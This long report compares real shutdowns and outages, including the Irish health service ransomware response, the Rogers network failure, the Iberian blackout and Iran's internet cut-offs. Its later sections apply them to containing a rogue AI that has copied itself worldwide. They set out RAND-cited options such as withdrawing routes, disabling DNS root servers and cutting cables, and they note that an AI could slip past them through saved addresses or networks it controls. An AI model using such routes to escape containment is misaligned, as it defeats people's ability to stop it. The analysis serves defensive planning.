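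Nobody has estimated how many machines the shutdown saved. Most workstations seem to have escaped, but some were probably switched off for the night, and the attackers may have cared mainly about servers. PwC concludes only that the shutdown ended the attackers' access and limited what more they could do. The attackers had already copied some data before the shutdown, and samples later appeared online.

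PwC calls the full shutdown the most pragmatic choice available. The National Healthcare Network was "flat", with few internal boundaries, so an intruder in one organisation could reach many others. The HSE had not planned or rehearsed a partial shutdown. At 5:10 a.m. its staff did not know which hospitals the attackers had entered, and a wrong guess could have left a route open. The full shutdown seems to have been the right choice that morning, but the HSE had so few options because it had kept the network flat so that staff could easily reach applications.

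The HSE had little monitoring in place before the shutdown, so switching systems off did little to reduce it. The HSE did not collect logs centrally, and the ransomware had encrypted the server that gathered antivirus alerts. At 4:30 p.m. the investigators began installing their own monitoring software, which could report only from machines that were switched on and connected.

### What stopped working

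Staff lost email, networked telephones, patient records, laboratory systems and payroll. That morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals said they were cancelling at least some services. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected.

Laboratory staff received handwritten requests, typed them in and sent results back on paper, which took longer and made mistakes more likely. Four maternity hospitals lost their electronic records, including patients' histories. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, leaving some cancer patients halfway through treatment. Hospitals that could not open these patients' treatment plans needed new scans to continue safely. The HSE arranged urgent treatment in private hospitals. PwC describes a surgeon who telephoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation.

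Some of these losses would have happened even if the HSE had left every machine on. The table separates them from the losses caused by the shutdown, as far as the evidence allows.

| Service | Main cause of the outage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HSE email | Attack | The ransomware encrypted the HSE's own mail servers |
| National systems at less affected hospitals | Shutdown | Local systems mostly still worked, but the HSE had withdrawn access to national ones |
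| Sharing of X-rays and scans | Shutdown, at least at first | The HSE took the national imaging system offline |
| Online vaccination system | Shutdown | It was separate from the encrypted systems and was offline for only a few hours |
| Hospitals with encrypted local systems | Attack | They needed decryption or rebuilding before they could reconnect |

According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, hospitals could still take X-rays, but staff could not see older images or send new ones to colleagues elsewhere. Imaging began to return at the first hospital within days, apparently before the HSE had a way to decrypt its files.

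The central IT office told everyone to power down and wait for instructions. PwC describes one hospital that instead hired a company to examine its systems. The company reported that the ransomware had not affected them, and the hospital resumed critical radiotherapy within the first week. This suggests that some other hospitals waited longer than they needed to, although PwC elsewhere lists the same hospital among those where investigators found encrypted files. The company either examined only part of the hospital's network or missed something, in which case the early restart was riskier than it seemed.

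How much harm patients suffered is unknown. PwC found little usable data, partly because hospitals were still typing up paper records, and Covid-19 was disrupting the same services.

### Finding out what to restore

The HSE had more than a thousand applications but no complete list of them. Responders had to quickly work out what each one did, who owned it, which servers it ran on and, in some cases, whether anyone still needed it. They had to ask suppliers about some of them. The HSE also had no offline copies of its network diagrams. On 15 May it sent questionnaires to the voluntary hospitals, which are independent but publicly funded, to find out which hospitals the attackers had entered.

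Without a full list of systems, responders could not rank them by clinical importance. They started with foundational systems, such as the central login system, which they recovered within days, and with seven applications that the HSE had listed as essential under an EU cybersecurity law. From 19 May, clinicians' priorities began to change the order. After the teams moved into a shared centre on 21 May, they aimed to restore whole clinical services, with every system each service depended on, because a laboratory application is of little use if doctors still can't identify the patient or receive the result.

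The HSE prioritised restoring national systems. This helped the most hospitals at once, but those with unusual local systems and few IT staff had to wait. The central IT office had about 350 people for the whole health service, and work often had to wait for the few people who knew a particular system. Members of the Defence Forces helped organise the response.

### The attackers' decryption key

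The attackers had demanded almost $20 million, which the HSE did not pay. On 20 May they still posted a link to a program that would unlock the files. Mandiant, the security company investigating the attack, tested it the next day and then built a more stable version.

Until then the HSE had been restoring systems from backups. The ransomware had encrypted some of the online backups, and staff had copied data to offline tape only periodically. The backup system was designed to recover one machine at a time. PwC considers it highly likely that, without the attackers' program, the HSE would have lost some data permanently and taken considerably longer to recover. Another organisation with similar backups could face an outage longer than the HSE's four months, because it could not count on the attackers to help.

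A decrypted server was not necessarily safe to reconnect, since the intruders might have left a way back in. At least one possibly compromised system had gone back online without clearance before 24 May, when the HSE and Mandiant issued "go-to-green" rules that every system had to meet to rejoin the network. Hospitals where the attackers had been active reconnected in three stages: internal systems without the internet, then selected internet services, then normal use. The last hospital finished on 10 September.

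PwC gives the HSE's progress at four points.

| Date in 2021 | Servers decrypted | Applications restored |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | about 47% | about 51% |
| 20 July | about 94% | about 86% |
| 17 August | 100% | about 95% |
| 21 September | 100% | about 99% (1,075 of 1,087) |

These percentages count a minor office program the same as a hospital's patient records. After one month the HSE had restored 64 percent of business applications but only 48 percent of those used in acute hospitals, even though it was trying to restore clinical services first. A restored application might also work badly. Staff reported more than 38,000 email problems after the attack, including empty mailboxes, and over 20,000 of them were reported after 20 July, when most servers were back. Hospitals also had months of paper notes to enter, and the HSE told the auditor that some data could not be recovered.

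Most of the four months seems to have been spent repairing damage from the attack and making up for poor preparation. The shutdown caused much of the disruption in the first days at places whose own systems still worked. The time spent on security checks is harder to attribute to either the attack or the shutdown. Because the HSE had disconnected its systems, it had to check them before restoring service, but it would have needed to check them even if it had kept them on, since the attackers had controlled powerful accounts for a week before the encryption. Staff could have avoided the time spent compiling lists by doing that work before any attack.

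The attack directly cost the HSE €37 million in running expenses and €14 million in capital spending in 2021. The auditor warns that these figures exclude costs at the voluntary hospitals and the time staff spent restoring services and typing up records. The HSE initially estimated that better cybersecurity would cost almost €657 million over seven years. Much of that would correct weaknesses that existed before the attack, so counting it as damage would be misleading. None of these figures separates the cost of the encryption from that of the shutdown.

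### Jaguar Land Rover stops its factories

Four years later, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) also switched systems off in response to an intrusion. Its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), published on 2 September, said the company had acted immediately by "proactively shutting down our systems". JLR had no evidence at that stage that the attackers had stolen customer data, but production and sales were severely disrupted.

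On 23 September JLR extended the halt in production until 1 October. Two days later, it announced that it had increased its capacity to process invoices so that it could clear a backlog of payments to suppliers. It also said its parts centre was returning to full operation, which would let dealers keep servicing cars. JLR did not say until 29 September that some manufacturing would resume in the coming days. Restoring payments and parts first made sense because it reduced the harm to other businesses and to drivers while the factories were still closed.

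Jaguar Land Rover's (JLR's) UK production stopped for five weeks from 1 September, and in October full recovery was not expected until January 2026, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, put the cost to the UK economy at about £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The modelled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025, in Reinsurance News). The cost could be higher if the attack significantly affected JLR's operational technology.

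The £1.9 billion estimate works out to about £54 million for each of the 35 days of the stoppage. That overstates the cost of one more day offline, because part of the loss comes from the slow return to normal output afterwards. The estimate also combines the effects of the attack and the shutdown. It does not include the damage the intruders would have done if the network had stayed on, which one would need to know to judge whether switching off was worthwhile.

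JLR's suppliers bore part of the cost but had no say in the decision. A company that applies the earlier rule but counts only its own losses will underestimate the daily cost of an outage, so it may disconnect too readily or spend too little on preparing to restart quickly. But it may also ignore the harm to its suppliers if it stays online and spreads the intrusion to them.

### Co-op's early disconnection

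Co-op, a British retail group, disconnected early when attackers entered its systems in 2025, and it reportedly avoided encryption. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) also described its shutdown as immediate, and its first statement does not mention encryption. Without knowing how long the attackers had been inside each company and what they had reached, one can't tell whether Co-op disconnected at an earlier stage of its attack than JLR did.

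Even an identical shutdown would probably have cost JLR more per day than Co-op. A shop can sell what is on its shelves while staff order new stock by hand, at least for a few days. A car factory needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, so losing the systems that schedule them can stop the whole line. Companies that avoid encryption can still be harmed, because intruders may copy data before anyone disconnects them.

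Ireland's HSE and Department of Health offer a fairer comparison, because the same ransomware attacked both on the same day. The department also switched off some services, including email, while it checked its systems. Its security software had blocked nearly all the encryption, and it restored email by 20 May, six days later, by moving to a cloud service. It regained access to a set of shared government tools on 14 June. The ransomware encrypted the HSE's mail servers, and staff there were still reporting email faults in September. The department is far smaller, which explains some of the difference, but its experience supports the view that an outage is much shorter when responders only have to check systems, not repair them.

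### Colonial Pipeline and systems nobody could clear

Operators sometimes shut down equipment that may not be infected. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, stopped its pipeline after a ransomware attack. The operators could not tell whether the control systems were infected.

An invented example shows why stopping can be reasonable in this position, and why a quick check is valuable. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that attackers have reached the control systems, and that if they have, leaving the equipment running would cause €300 million of damage. The expected harm is

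0.2 × €300 million = €60 million

If a shutdown would last five days and cost €8 million a day, or €40 million in all, the operator should stop its systems. If inspectors then find no sign of the attackers after one day, and the estimated chance of harm falls to 2 percent, the expected harm is €6 million. The remaining four days would cost €32 million, so the operator should restart. The inspection saves €26 million after allowing for the remaining risk.

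The example assumes that the operator can estimate the probability of infection, which is very hard in the first hours, and that the inspection is reliable. An operator without separate logs from the control systems may learn nothing from a day's inspection, and the shutdown will then continue even if the equipment is clean. A well-monitored boundary between office computers and control systems can therefore shorten an outage even when the attackers never try to cross it.

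### Preparations that shorten an outage

The HSE had hosted Ireland's online vaccination system in the cloud, apart from its other systems, to make it more secure. This segmentation helped limit the system's outage to a few hours. Separating hospitals from one another would have helped less if each still relied on the same national records and images. To run alone, a hospital also needs local copies of the information its staff use most, or a practised way of working on paper. PwC found that services which still kept paper records were arguably the best prepared for a long outage.

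Keeping an inventory costs less than redesigning a network. PwC recommends maintaining a current list of systems, ranked by importance and matched to the services that depend on them, and keeping a copy with the network diagrams in a separate cloud store. The list should also record which systems can't start without others, since the HSE discovered many of these dependencies only during the recovery.

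The main test of an organisation's backups is whether it can restore everything at once. PwC advises keeping copies that attackers can't reach even if they control the whole live network, and rehearsing how to restore all systems to the same point in time. If a hospital restores its systems to different times, it might end up with Thursday's patient list alongside Tuesday's laboratory results. A rehearsal would also have shown the HSE that its backup system could not handle thousands of servers.

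Like England's hospitals in 2017, the HSE had no agreed way to reach its staff without its own network, and it had no central list of their contact details. It texted all work devices at about 2 p.m., nearly nine hours after deciding to disconnect. The national broadcaster had been covering the attack since 7 a.m., and the HSE had already posted about it on Twitter. Senior managers received clean mailboxes on 15 May. The first clean laptops went out from 19 May, when the HSE also allowed staff to use personal email. Teams adopted several messaging services at once and had trouble finding one another. In August the HSE had to tell staff to stop using personal accounts and delete the data they had stored there.

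Before the attack, the HSE had only run pilot projects to move its email to a cloud service. PwC thinks the ransomware would probably have had little effect on email if the HSE had finished the move. Staff would still have needed a safe device and a way to log in that did not depend on the systems the HSE had switched off.

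## Rogers and the Iberian blackout, restoring services without communications

Ireland's health service could still text its staff after it disconnected, because the country's mobile networks were working. The Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost both its mobile and internet services in July 2022, and Spain and Portugal lost their electricity in April 2025. Both events were accidents, the first caused by a configuration error and the second by a runaway rise in voltage. In each case, engineers had to restart a very large system while some of their usual communication links were down, as they would after a deliberate shutdown on the same scale.

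### A deleted filter

Rogers sent its mobile and fixed-line traffic through one core network, a set of central routers that pass data between regions and to other companies. In mid-2022 it was upgrading this core in seven phases. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, explains what went wrong in the sixth phase.

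At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time on Friday 8 July, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which link the outer parts of the network to the core. The filter had restricted which routes those routers passed on. Without it, they sent the core routers the full list of routes to the rest of the internet. Rogers had not limited how many routes a core router would accept, so the core routers ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. By 4:58 a.m. more than 12 million customers had no service.

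Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but its scoring method lowered the rating after each successful phase. By the sixth phase the rating was "low", so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval.

### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers controlled its equipment through a management network that ran over the same core. When the core failed, engineers could no longer log in to the routers remotely or read their error logs. The operations centre had no connection from another company, so Rogers had to send people to the equipment. Staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre.

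They also had trouble talking to one another, since most of them used Rogers for their phones and home internet. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company began sending SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites. Earlier, at 6 a.m., more than an hour after the crash, its chief technology officer had warned his counterparts at Bell and TELUS, the other large carriers, about possible cyberattacks. This suggests that Rogers had not yet ruled out an attack.

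Engineers needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. They had made several changes that night and did not know which one to reverse. At first they concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, and overlooked the distribution routers that were flooding them.

Restoring service took another 12 hours or so. Rogers brought its regions back gradually and limited how many phones could register at once, because millions of phones reconnecting together can overload a newly restored network. It had learned this from an outage in April 2021. By 7 a.m. on 9 July, about 26 hours after the deletion, services were largely back.

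Engineers who had shut a network down on purpose would know what they had switched off, so they could skip most of the diagnosis that took up over half of this outage. They would still need access to the equipment to switch it back on, and would have to reconnect customers gradually.

Xona Partners relied mainly on Rogers' own answers and meetings with its staff. The published version of its report leaves out many details, including what share of emergency calls got through.

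### Emergency calls and card payments

Many Rogers customers could not reach 9-1-1, even where another company's mobile network was working. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to them instead of looking for another network, but the masts could not pass the calls on. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks when Rogers' core network briefly recovered, and some newer phones switched to another carrier automatically. Other customers could have removed their SIM cards to make their phones search for another network, but Rogers did not tell them this.

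More emergency calls might have gone through if Rogers' masts had also stopped transmitting, because phones would then have looked for another network. However, Xona Partners say it is unknown whether the other carriers could have handled more than 10 million extra customers.

Rogers took nearly four hours to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 network. Pelmorex, which distributes public warnings in Canada, heard about the outage from the news and contacted Rogers itself. Rogers did not confirm until 11:19 a.m. that its mobile customers would not receive warnings. A tornado or wildfire warning that morning would not have reached them, and the authority issuing it might not have known.

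The outage also disrupted card payments and electronic transfers, because the payment network Interac used Rogers for its connections. A shop could lose card payments even if it bought internet service from another provider. The published review does not include a count of failed payments. Rogers said many hospitals and large infrastructure customers had backup connections, but Interac evidently had none that could keep its service running.

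### What Rogers changed

Rogers has since limited how many routes its routers will accept and built a separate management network. It has also connected its operations centre and other important sites through other companies, and given competitors' SIM cards to everyone on its incident teams. Xona Partners consider these measures satisfactory. The changes would probably have shortened the 2022 outage considerably, because engineers could have read the error logs from the start.

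The company also decided to give its mobile and fixed-line networks separate cores, at a cost of C$261 million, so that one error could not disable both. This work was unfinished when Xona Partners reviewed it, and in July 2024 the regulator was still asking for progress reports, according to MobileSyrup (2024). In September 2022, twelve Canadian telecoms companies agreed to help carry one another's emergency calls if they have the capacity.

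Much of this protection depends on other carriers' networks. It works when one company fails, but a national shutdown would also disable the borrowed SIM cards and backup connections. Satellite links could replace some of these backups, and Rogers was considering them for its most important sites.

### How a grid restarts from nothing

On 28 April 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's conclusion that several weaknesses combined, including poor voltage control and power plants that disconnected in quick succession. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, which caused more plants to disconnect.

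The collapse was far too fast for anyone to discuss by telephone. According to the panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the first large group of generators disconnected at 12:32:57. Within 24 seconds, automatic equipment had cut the power lines to France and Morocco, and the rest of Europe kept its power. The connection to France could have spread the failure there, but it was also one of the fastest ways to restore power in Spain. Eleven minutes after the cut, operators were using one of the French lines to bring electricity back into the country.

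Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run before the generator does. After a total blackout, operators begin with a few plants that can start without an outside supply, a process called a black start. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because falling water turns the turbine, and a small battery or diesel generator can power the controls.

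The first plant sends power along a line to another power station, which can then start. Together they supply a small area, called an island, that has no connection to the rest of the grid. Operators add customers in small blocks, because an island that takes on too much demand at once will fail again. As the islands grow, operators join them together.

Communication matters more at some steps than at others.

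| Step | Communication needed |
|---|---|
| Start the first plant | An instruction to begin |
| Send power to the next station | Voice contact between the control room and both sites, and voltage readings |
| Reconnect customers | Frequent contact with the local distribution companies, so that demand matches supply |
| Join two islands | Frequency and voltage readings from both, and agreement on when to connect them |

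Before joining two islands, operators must synchronize their alternating currents. Equipment at the connecting switch can check this locally. To monitor a whole country's grid, control rooms use sensors that mark each reading with a precise time, usually obtained from satellites. If the sensors' clocks disagree, operators can't tell whether two readings describe the same moment. According to Digital Substation, Spain and Portugal had too few of these sensors for investigators to fully reconstruct the minutes before the blackout.

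### From 12:33 p.m. to the next morning

The restoration began with help from abroad and from Spanish hydroelectric plants. The times below are local and come from ENTSO-E (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) and the trade publications Modern Power Systems and Power Peak Digest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 p.m. | Spain and Portugal lose power |
| 12:44 p.m. | A line from France brings power into Spain |
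| 1:04 p.m. | The connection with Morocco returns |
| By about 1:30 p.m. | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin a black start |
| 3:30 p.m. | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 4:11 p.m. | Portugal's first black-start plant succeeds after failed attempts |
| 5:26 p.m. | Portugal's second black-start plant succeeds |
| 6:36 p.m. | The first line between Spain and Portugal returns |
| 9:35 p.m. | A larger line between them returns |
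| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back |
| About 4 a.m. | Spain's transmission grid is fully back |
| 7 a.m. | Spain is supplying 99.95 percent of demand |

Portugal started more slowly because it borders only Spain, which could not supply it at first. One of its two black-start plants took more than three and a half hours to start, and the other took almost five. Even so, Portugal finished restoring power about three and a half hours before Spain. Its grid is much smaller, and power from Spain sped up the work from early evening.

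Some homes can remain without electricity after the transmission grid is restored, because local companies must still reconnect their customers. This probably explains why accounts differ on how long the blackout lasted. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours, about an hour after Spain's transmission grid was restored.

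The grid operators stayed in touch throughout by direct calls, email and a shared alert system, according to Power Peak Digest. But the final report describes communication problems between several local distribution companies and large electricity users, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes. These companies and users have to agree on how much demand to reconnect. It is unclear how much the problems delayed restoration, and failed black starts and lines that repeatedly disconnected also caused delays.

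Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, wants communications guaranteed for at least 24 hours after a blackout, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). This would have covered the Iberian restoration with about eight hours to spare. The panel also says operators should test black-start plants every three years and after any major change to their voltage controls or protective equipment.

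### When the batteries run out first

Engineers need telecoms to restore electricity after a blackout, but the equipment they rely on also needs power. Batteries and generators keep it running when the grid fails, but only for a limited time.

Large data centres kept running on backup power during the blackout, according to Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*. Traffic still fell by 33 to 70 percent at four major Iberian internet exchanges, the sites where networks pass traffic to one another. Much of the drop probably came from homes and offices whose equipment had no power. The blackout also disrupted networks in Morocco and Angola because they reached the rest of the internet through Iberia.

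The industry standard requires data centres to store enough fuel for 12 hours. Spain's grid took 16 hours to return, so a Spanish data centre with only the required fuel and no deliveries would have shut down four hours before power returned. Fuel deliveries are hard to arrange when telephones and petrol pumps aren't working.

Mobile masts usually have much smaller reserves, often a few hours of battery power, and the fall in exchange traffic can't show how long Iberian masts lasted. An invented example shows how an early failure could prolong a blackout. Let R be the hours a restart would take with good communications, B the hours the masts' batteries last, and s the speed of work after they fail, as a fraction of normal speed. If the batteries fail before the restart is complete, the blackout lasts

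T = B + (R − B) / s

Suppose the restart should take 10 hours, the batteries last 6, and crews then work at half speed because they have to drive between sites to talk. The total is

6 + (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 14 hours

Data centres with 12 hours of fuel would have outlasted a 10-hour blackout, but they fail in this longer one. Their failure could slow the crews even more.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because power returns area by area and crews could restore supply early to the masts they need most. The result also depends heavily on how much crews rely on public networks. If the grid company has its own telephones with long-lasting batteries, and work slows only to 90 percent of normal speed, the blackout lasts about 10.4 hours. A private voice network for a few hundred people would then speed up the restart almost as much as bigger batteries on thousands of masts, but it would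 not help residents call an ambulance.

Backup sites may also fail together. Shreedhar and colleagues mapped the substations that probably supply 552 European buildings that house internet exchanges, then simulated failures. Losing the most central 5 percent of substations directly cut power to only 0.1 percent of exchange sites. Once the failure spread and split the grid into islands, the share of sites without power rose to between 9 and 52 percent, depending on how many islands kept their power.

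The researchers also withdrew test routes from real internet sites to see where traffic would go. Most of it moved to nearby sites, which in Europe often depend on the same power grid. An organisation that buys a second connection should therefore check where both get their electricity, as well as which companies sell them.

### Links to keep during a planned shutdown

Cutting a data network would not in itself cause a blackout, because power stations would keep running and automatic equipment would keep protecting them. But if something else failed during the cut, operators couldn't see it or coordinate repairs. Gruetzemacher's plan for AI incidents goes as far as shutting down power, which would make every backup battery start draining at once.

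The two accidents suggest five kinds of link that a large planned shutdown would have to leave running.

| Link | What depends on it | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' voice links | Agreement between power and telecoms engineers on each repair | Private or satellite telephones with at least 24 hours of backup power |
| Control data | Seeing and switching remote equipment | A separate management network with no route to the internet |
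| Time signals | Comparing readings from distant places | Satellite receivers, with accurate local clocks in reserve |
| Emergency calls | Ambulance, fire and police services | Mobile masts and the core behind them, with the gateways to the internet closed |
| Payments | Food, fuel and medicine | Dedicated lines between banks and payment companies, with cash in reserve |

Every exception to the shutdown leaves a path that the threat might use. Time signals are the safest to keep, because a satellite receiver doesn't transmit. Voice links are also fairly safe if they run on separate equipment. Control data is more dangerous, since an intruder who reaches the management network may be able to switch off the equipment it controls. Staff would have to check that network for intruders before the shutdown and limit it to a few known machines.

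On 4G networks, emergency calls pass through the same core as internet traffic. If an operator switched off the core but left its masts on, phones would stay attached to a network that couldn't connect those calls, as they did in Canada in 2022. Closing only the gateways to the internet would avoid this, but it wouldn't stop a threat already inside the operator's network. An operator that had to shut down its core should switch off its masts too, so that phones look for another network.

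Payments are the hardest service to preserve, because card terminals are in every shop and many reach the bank over ordinary internet connections. Keeping them all connected would mean leaving much of the network up. For a cut of a few hours, it may be better to let the terminals go offline, since some can approve small purchases without contacting the bank and send in the records later. The risks grow as the outage continues, because the bank can't check whether customers have the money, and people without cash may be unable to buy food.

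If the threat is slow enough, operators can prepare for a planned shutdown by filling fuel tanks, charging batteries, handing out satellite phones and sending technicians to the sites they may need to reach. To test these preparations, they would need to practise with the normal network switched off at one site. Rogers's drills before July 2022 did not reveal that its operations centre had no backup connection or that its staff had too few ways to reach each other.

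## Can a country or the whole internet be disconnected?

The Rogers outage took down one company's network, but to contain an AI system that had copied itself around the world, governments might have to cut the links between thousands of networks that no single authority controls. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice. He assumes an extreme case, in which the AI is spreading worldwide, can function without people to maintain it, and poses an imminent and catastrophic risk. He leaves out local measures, such as segmentation or cutting power to a data centre, which would suit a smaller incident better.

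### Withdrawing the routes

A small group of backbone companies, called Tier 1 providers, can reach the whole internet without paying anyone to carry their traffic. If they all simultaneously withdrew the routes they announce through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), most of the internet would become unreachable. All of the roughly 200,000 networks that Vermeer counts would have to do the same to make every part unreachable. Providers could also filter out every route their neighbours offer and ignore withdrawals, as happened by accident during a large outage in 2020. Ignoring withdrawals prolongs an outage because other networks keep sending traffic along paths that no longer work.

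Another approach targets the certificates that some networks use to check that a route announcement is genuine. Five regional registries are at the top of this system. If someone revoked the Tier 1 providers' certificates, networks using BGPSec, a secured version of BGP, would reject those providers' routes. But few networks would reject them, because few use BGPSec. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security scheme, only 15 percent had reviewed or tried out an early version of it.

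A shutdown through BGP would work only if three things were true:

- The US government could take control of nearly all Tier 1 providers at the same time.
- The AI could not build fast new routes through smaller or private networks.
- The providers could stop routing soon after the government took control.

Vermeer thinks most Tier 1 providers are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list of them. The US government might be able to compel the American ones to cooperate, but that could isolate the United States while leaving other countries connected to each other. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it. Vermeer most doubts that the AI could be kept from building new routes, since it might easily do so through machines it already controlled.

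Restoring the routes could be difficult too. When Rogers' core network failed, its engineers lost remote access to their own routers. Backbone companies that withdrew their routes could have the same problem at many more sites unless they managed their equipment over a separate network.

### Switching off the directory

Every lookup in the Domain Name System (DNS) ultimately depends on 13 root servers. Each is a group of machines, and the 13 groups contain nearly 2,000 machines in total. Twelve organisations operate them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore suggests that DNS might be an easier target than routing. The operators could switch the servers off or have them return false addresses.

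The effect would be delayed because other servers keep copies of earlier answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. A threat that doubled every hour would grow almost 17-million-fold in that time unless it ran out of machines first. Some network administrators also keep a copy of the root servers' file and could continue using it.

The larger weakness is that an AI may not need names. DNS exists mainly because people find names easier to use than numbers. A program could save the numerical addresses of its other copies before the shutdown and contact them directly. Most people could not do the same for their bank or doctor, so switching off the root servers would probably hurt people more than the AI.

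An accident in Germany in 2026 produced a smaller version of this outage. Some DNS servers use a system called DNSSEC to check a cryptographic signature on each answer. On 5 May the registry for names ending in .de replaced its signing keys and began issuing invalid signatures. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, reports that servers around the world that check signatures rejected every .de lookup until 23:15 UTC. Web pages didn't load and email bounced. The number of lookups rose because servers could not store the failed answers and kept trying again. Vermeer mentions an attack on DNSSEC's root keys but sets the idea aside because few networks use DNSSEC. The German error had wide effects despite that limited use, although it disrupted only name lookups.

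### Unplugging exchanges and cables

Cutting physical connections would also stop programs that don't need DNS or the usual routes. The main targets would be internet exchanges and undersea cables, which reportedly carry more than 99 percent of traffic between continents. Vermeer cites counts of 1,000 to 1,500 active exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables.

Internet exchanges in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of traffic. By one estimate, data centres in the county that includes Ashburn handled 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of the world's traffic.

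Disrupting traffic is easier than stopping it. When Shreedhar and colleagues withdrew test routes from real internet sites, most traffic moved to other sites nearby. Large technology companies also have private links, including undersea cables, that bypass the public exchanges. Satellites and connections within each country would remain. A complete disconnection would require near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people to unplug cables at hundreds of sites. Vermeer considers this physically impossible in the time available, and he expects that even losing every exchange would slow global traffic rather than halt it.

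| Method | What the United States would have to control | What an AI might still use |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Nearly all Tier 1 providers, many of them foreign | Smaller and private networks |
| Disabling DNS | 12 root server operators, three of them foreign | Saved numerical addresses |
| Unplugging exchanges and cables | Hundreds of sites and thousands of workers | Private links, domestic lines and satellites |

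All three methods would contain an AI at best, and responders would have to organise its eradication without the internet.

Vermeer's other two options are meant to destroy the AI or its hardware. One is to set off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. It would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the area of the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and other countries might mistake the launches for a nuclear attack. The other is to release AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt down its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work, but it is speculative, and people could lose control of these programs too. He suggests sending in the hunting programs before shutting down the internet, because they would also need the network to spread.

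### Iran's filtered border in June 2025

A national shutdown is much easier, and Iran has carried out several. *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), by Miaan Group and other internet-monitoring and anti-censorship groups, compares the methods. In 2019 the government had providers withdraw their BGP routes. Each provider did this separately, so the shutdown took more than 24 hours to cover the country. It also caused enormous collateral damage.

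In June 2025, during a war with Israel, Iran's authorities left the internet routes in place and filtered traffic at the border. Their equipment blocked or redirected DNS lookups for foreign sites, let through only approved kinds of traffic, and inspected data for signs of censorship-evasion tools. International traffic fell by about 90 percent. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, recorded a first drop on 13 June, another on 17 June and a near-complete shutdown by midday on 18 June, according to the Internet Society. Some traffic returned early on 21 June.

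Services on the National Information Network, Iran's state-run domestic network, mostly kept working. A country that cut its foreign links to contain an AI would want this kind of separation. But Iranians also relied on foreign services for urgent needs. Some got lost while fleeing because they could not open Google Maps. The government also blocked one-time passwords sent from abroad, so people could not sign in to secure messaging services on a new device.

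Some people still got past the filter. Psiphon, a tool for evading censorship, connected 1.5 million people at the height of the shutdown, about a third of its usual number. Many such connections were too slow for anything but basic text.

The shutdown also made outside measurement harder. Monitors that track BGP routes missed the cut because Iran's networks were still announcing their routes. Tests run from inside the country fell sharply, according to a 2026 measurement paper summarised by Lantern, which makes another evasion tool. OONI, a project that collects these tests from volunteers, received 121,333 from Iran in June 2025, an average of about 4,000 a day. Over 19 and 20 June it received fewer than 200.

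Outside observers learned more by trying to connect to Iranian services. The Internet Society sent randomised probes to many services, compared the results with normal periods, and found that the shutdown had come in phases and affected networks differently. Censys' *Iran's Internet* (2025) used scans to trace the recovery, and found that nearly all the networks slowest to recover sent their traffic through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. According to Lantern, one network that researchers had been using for unrelated tests stayed unreachable until 25 June, four days after national traffic began to recover.

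These methods can show whether a server answers but not what is running on it. Defenders who wanted to know whether an AI was still copying itself inside a disconnected country would need sensors there and some way to get the readings out.

### Two longer shutdowns in 2026

On 8 January 2026, during protests that had grown into calls for a change of leadership, Iran disconnected itself from the internet again. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) gives Cloudflare's timings. At 11:50 UTC, Iranian networks withdrew 98.5 percent of their announced IPv6 addresses (IPv6 is the newer of the internet's two addressing systems). Traffic fell by nearly 90 percent between 16:30 and 17:00 and was effectively zero by about 18:45.

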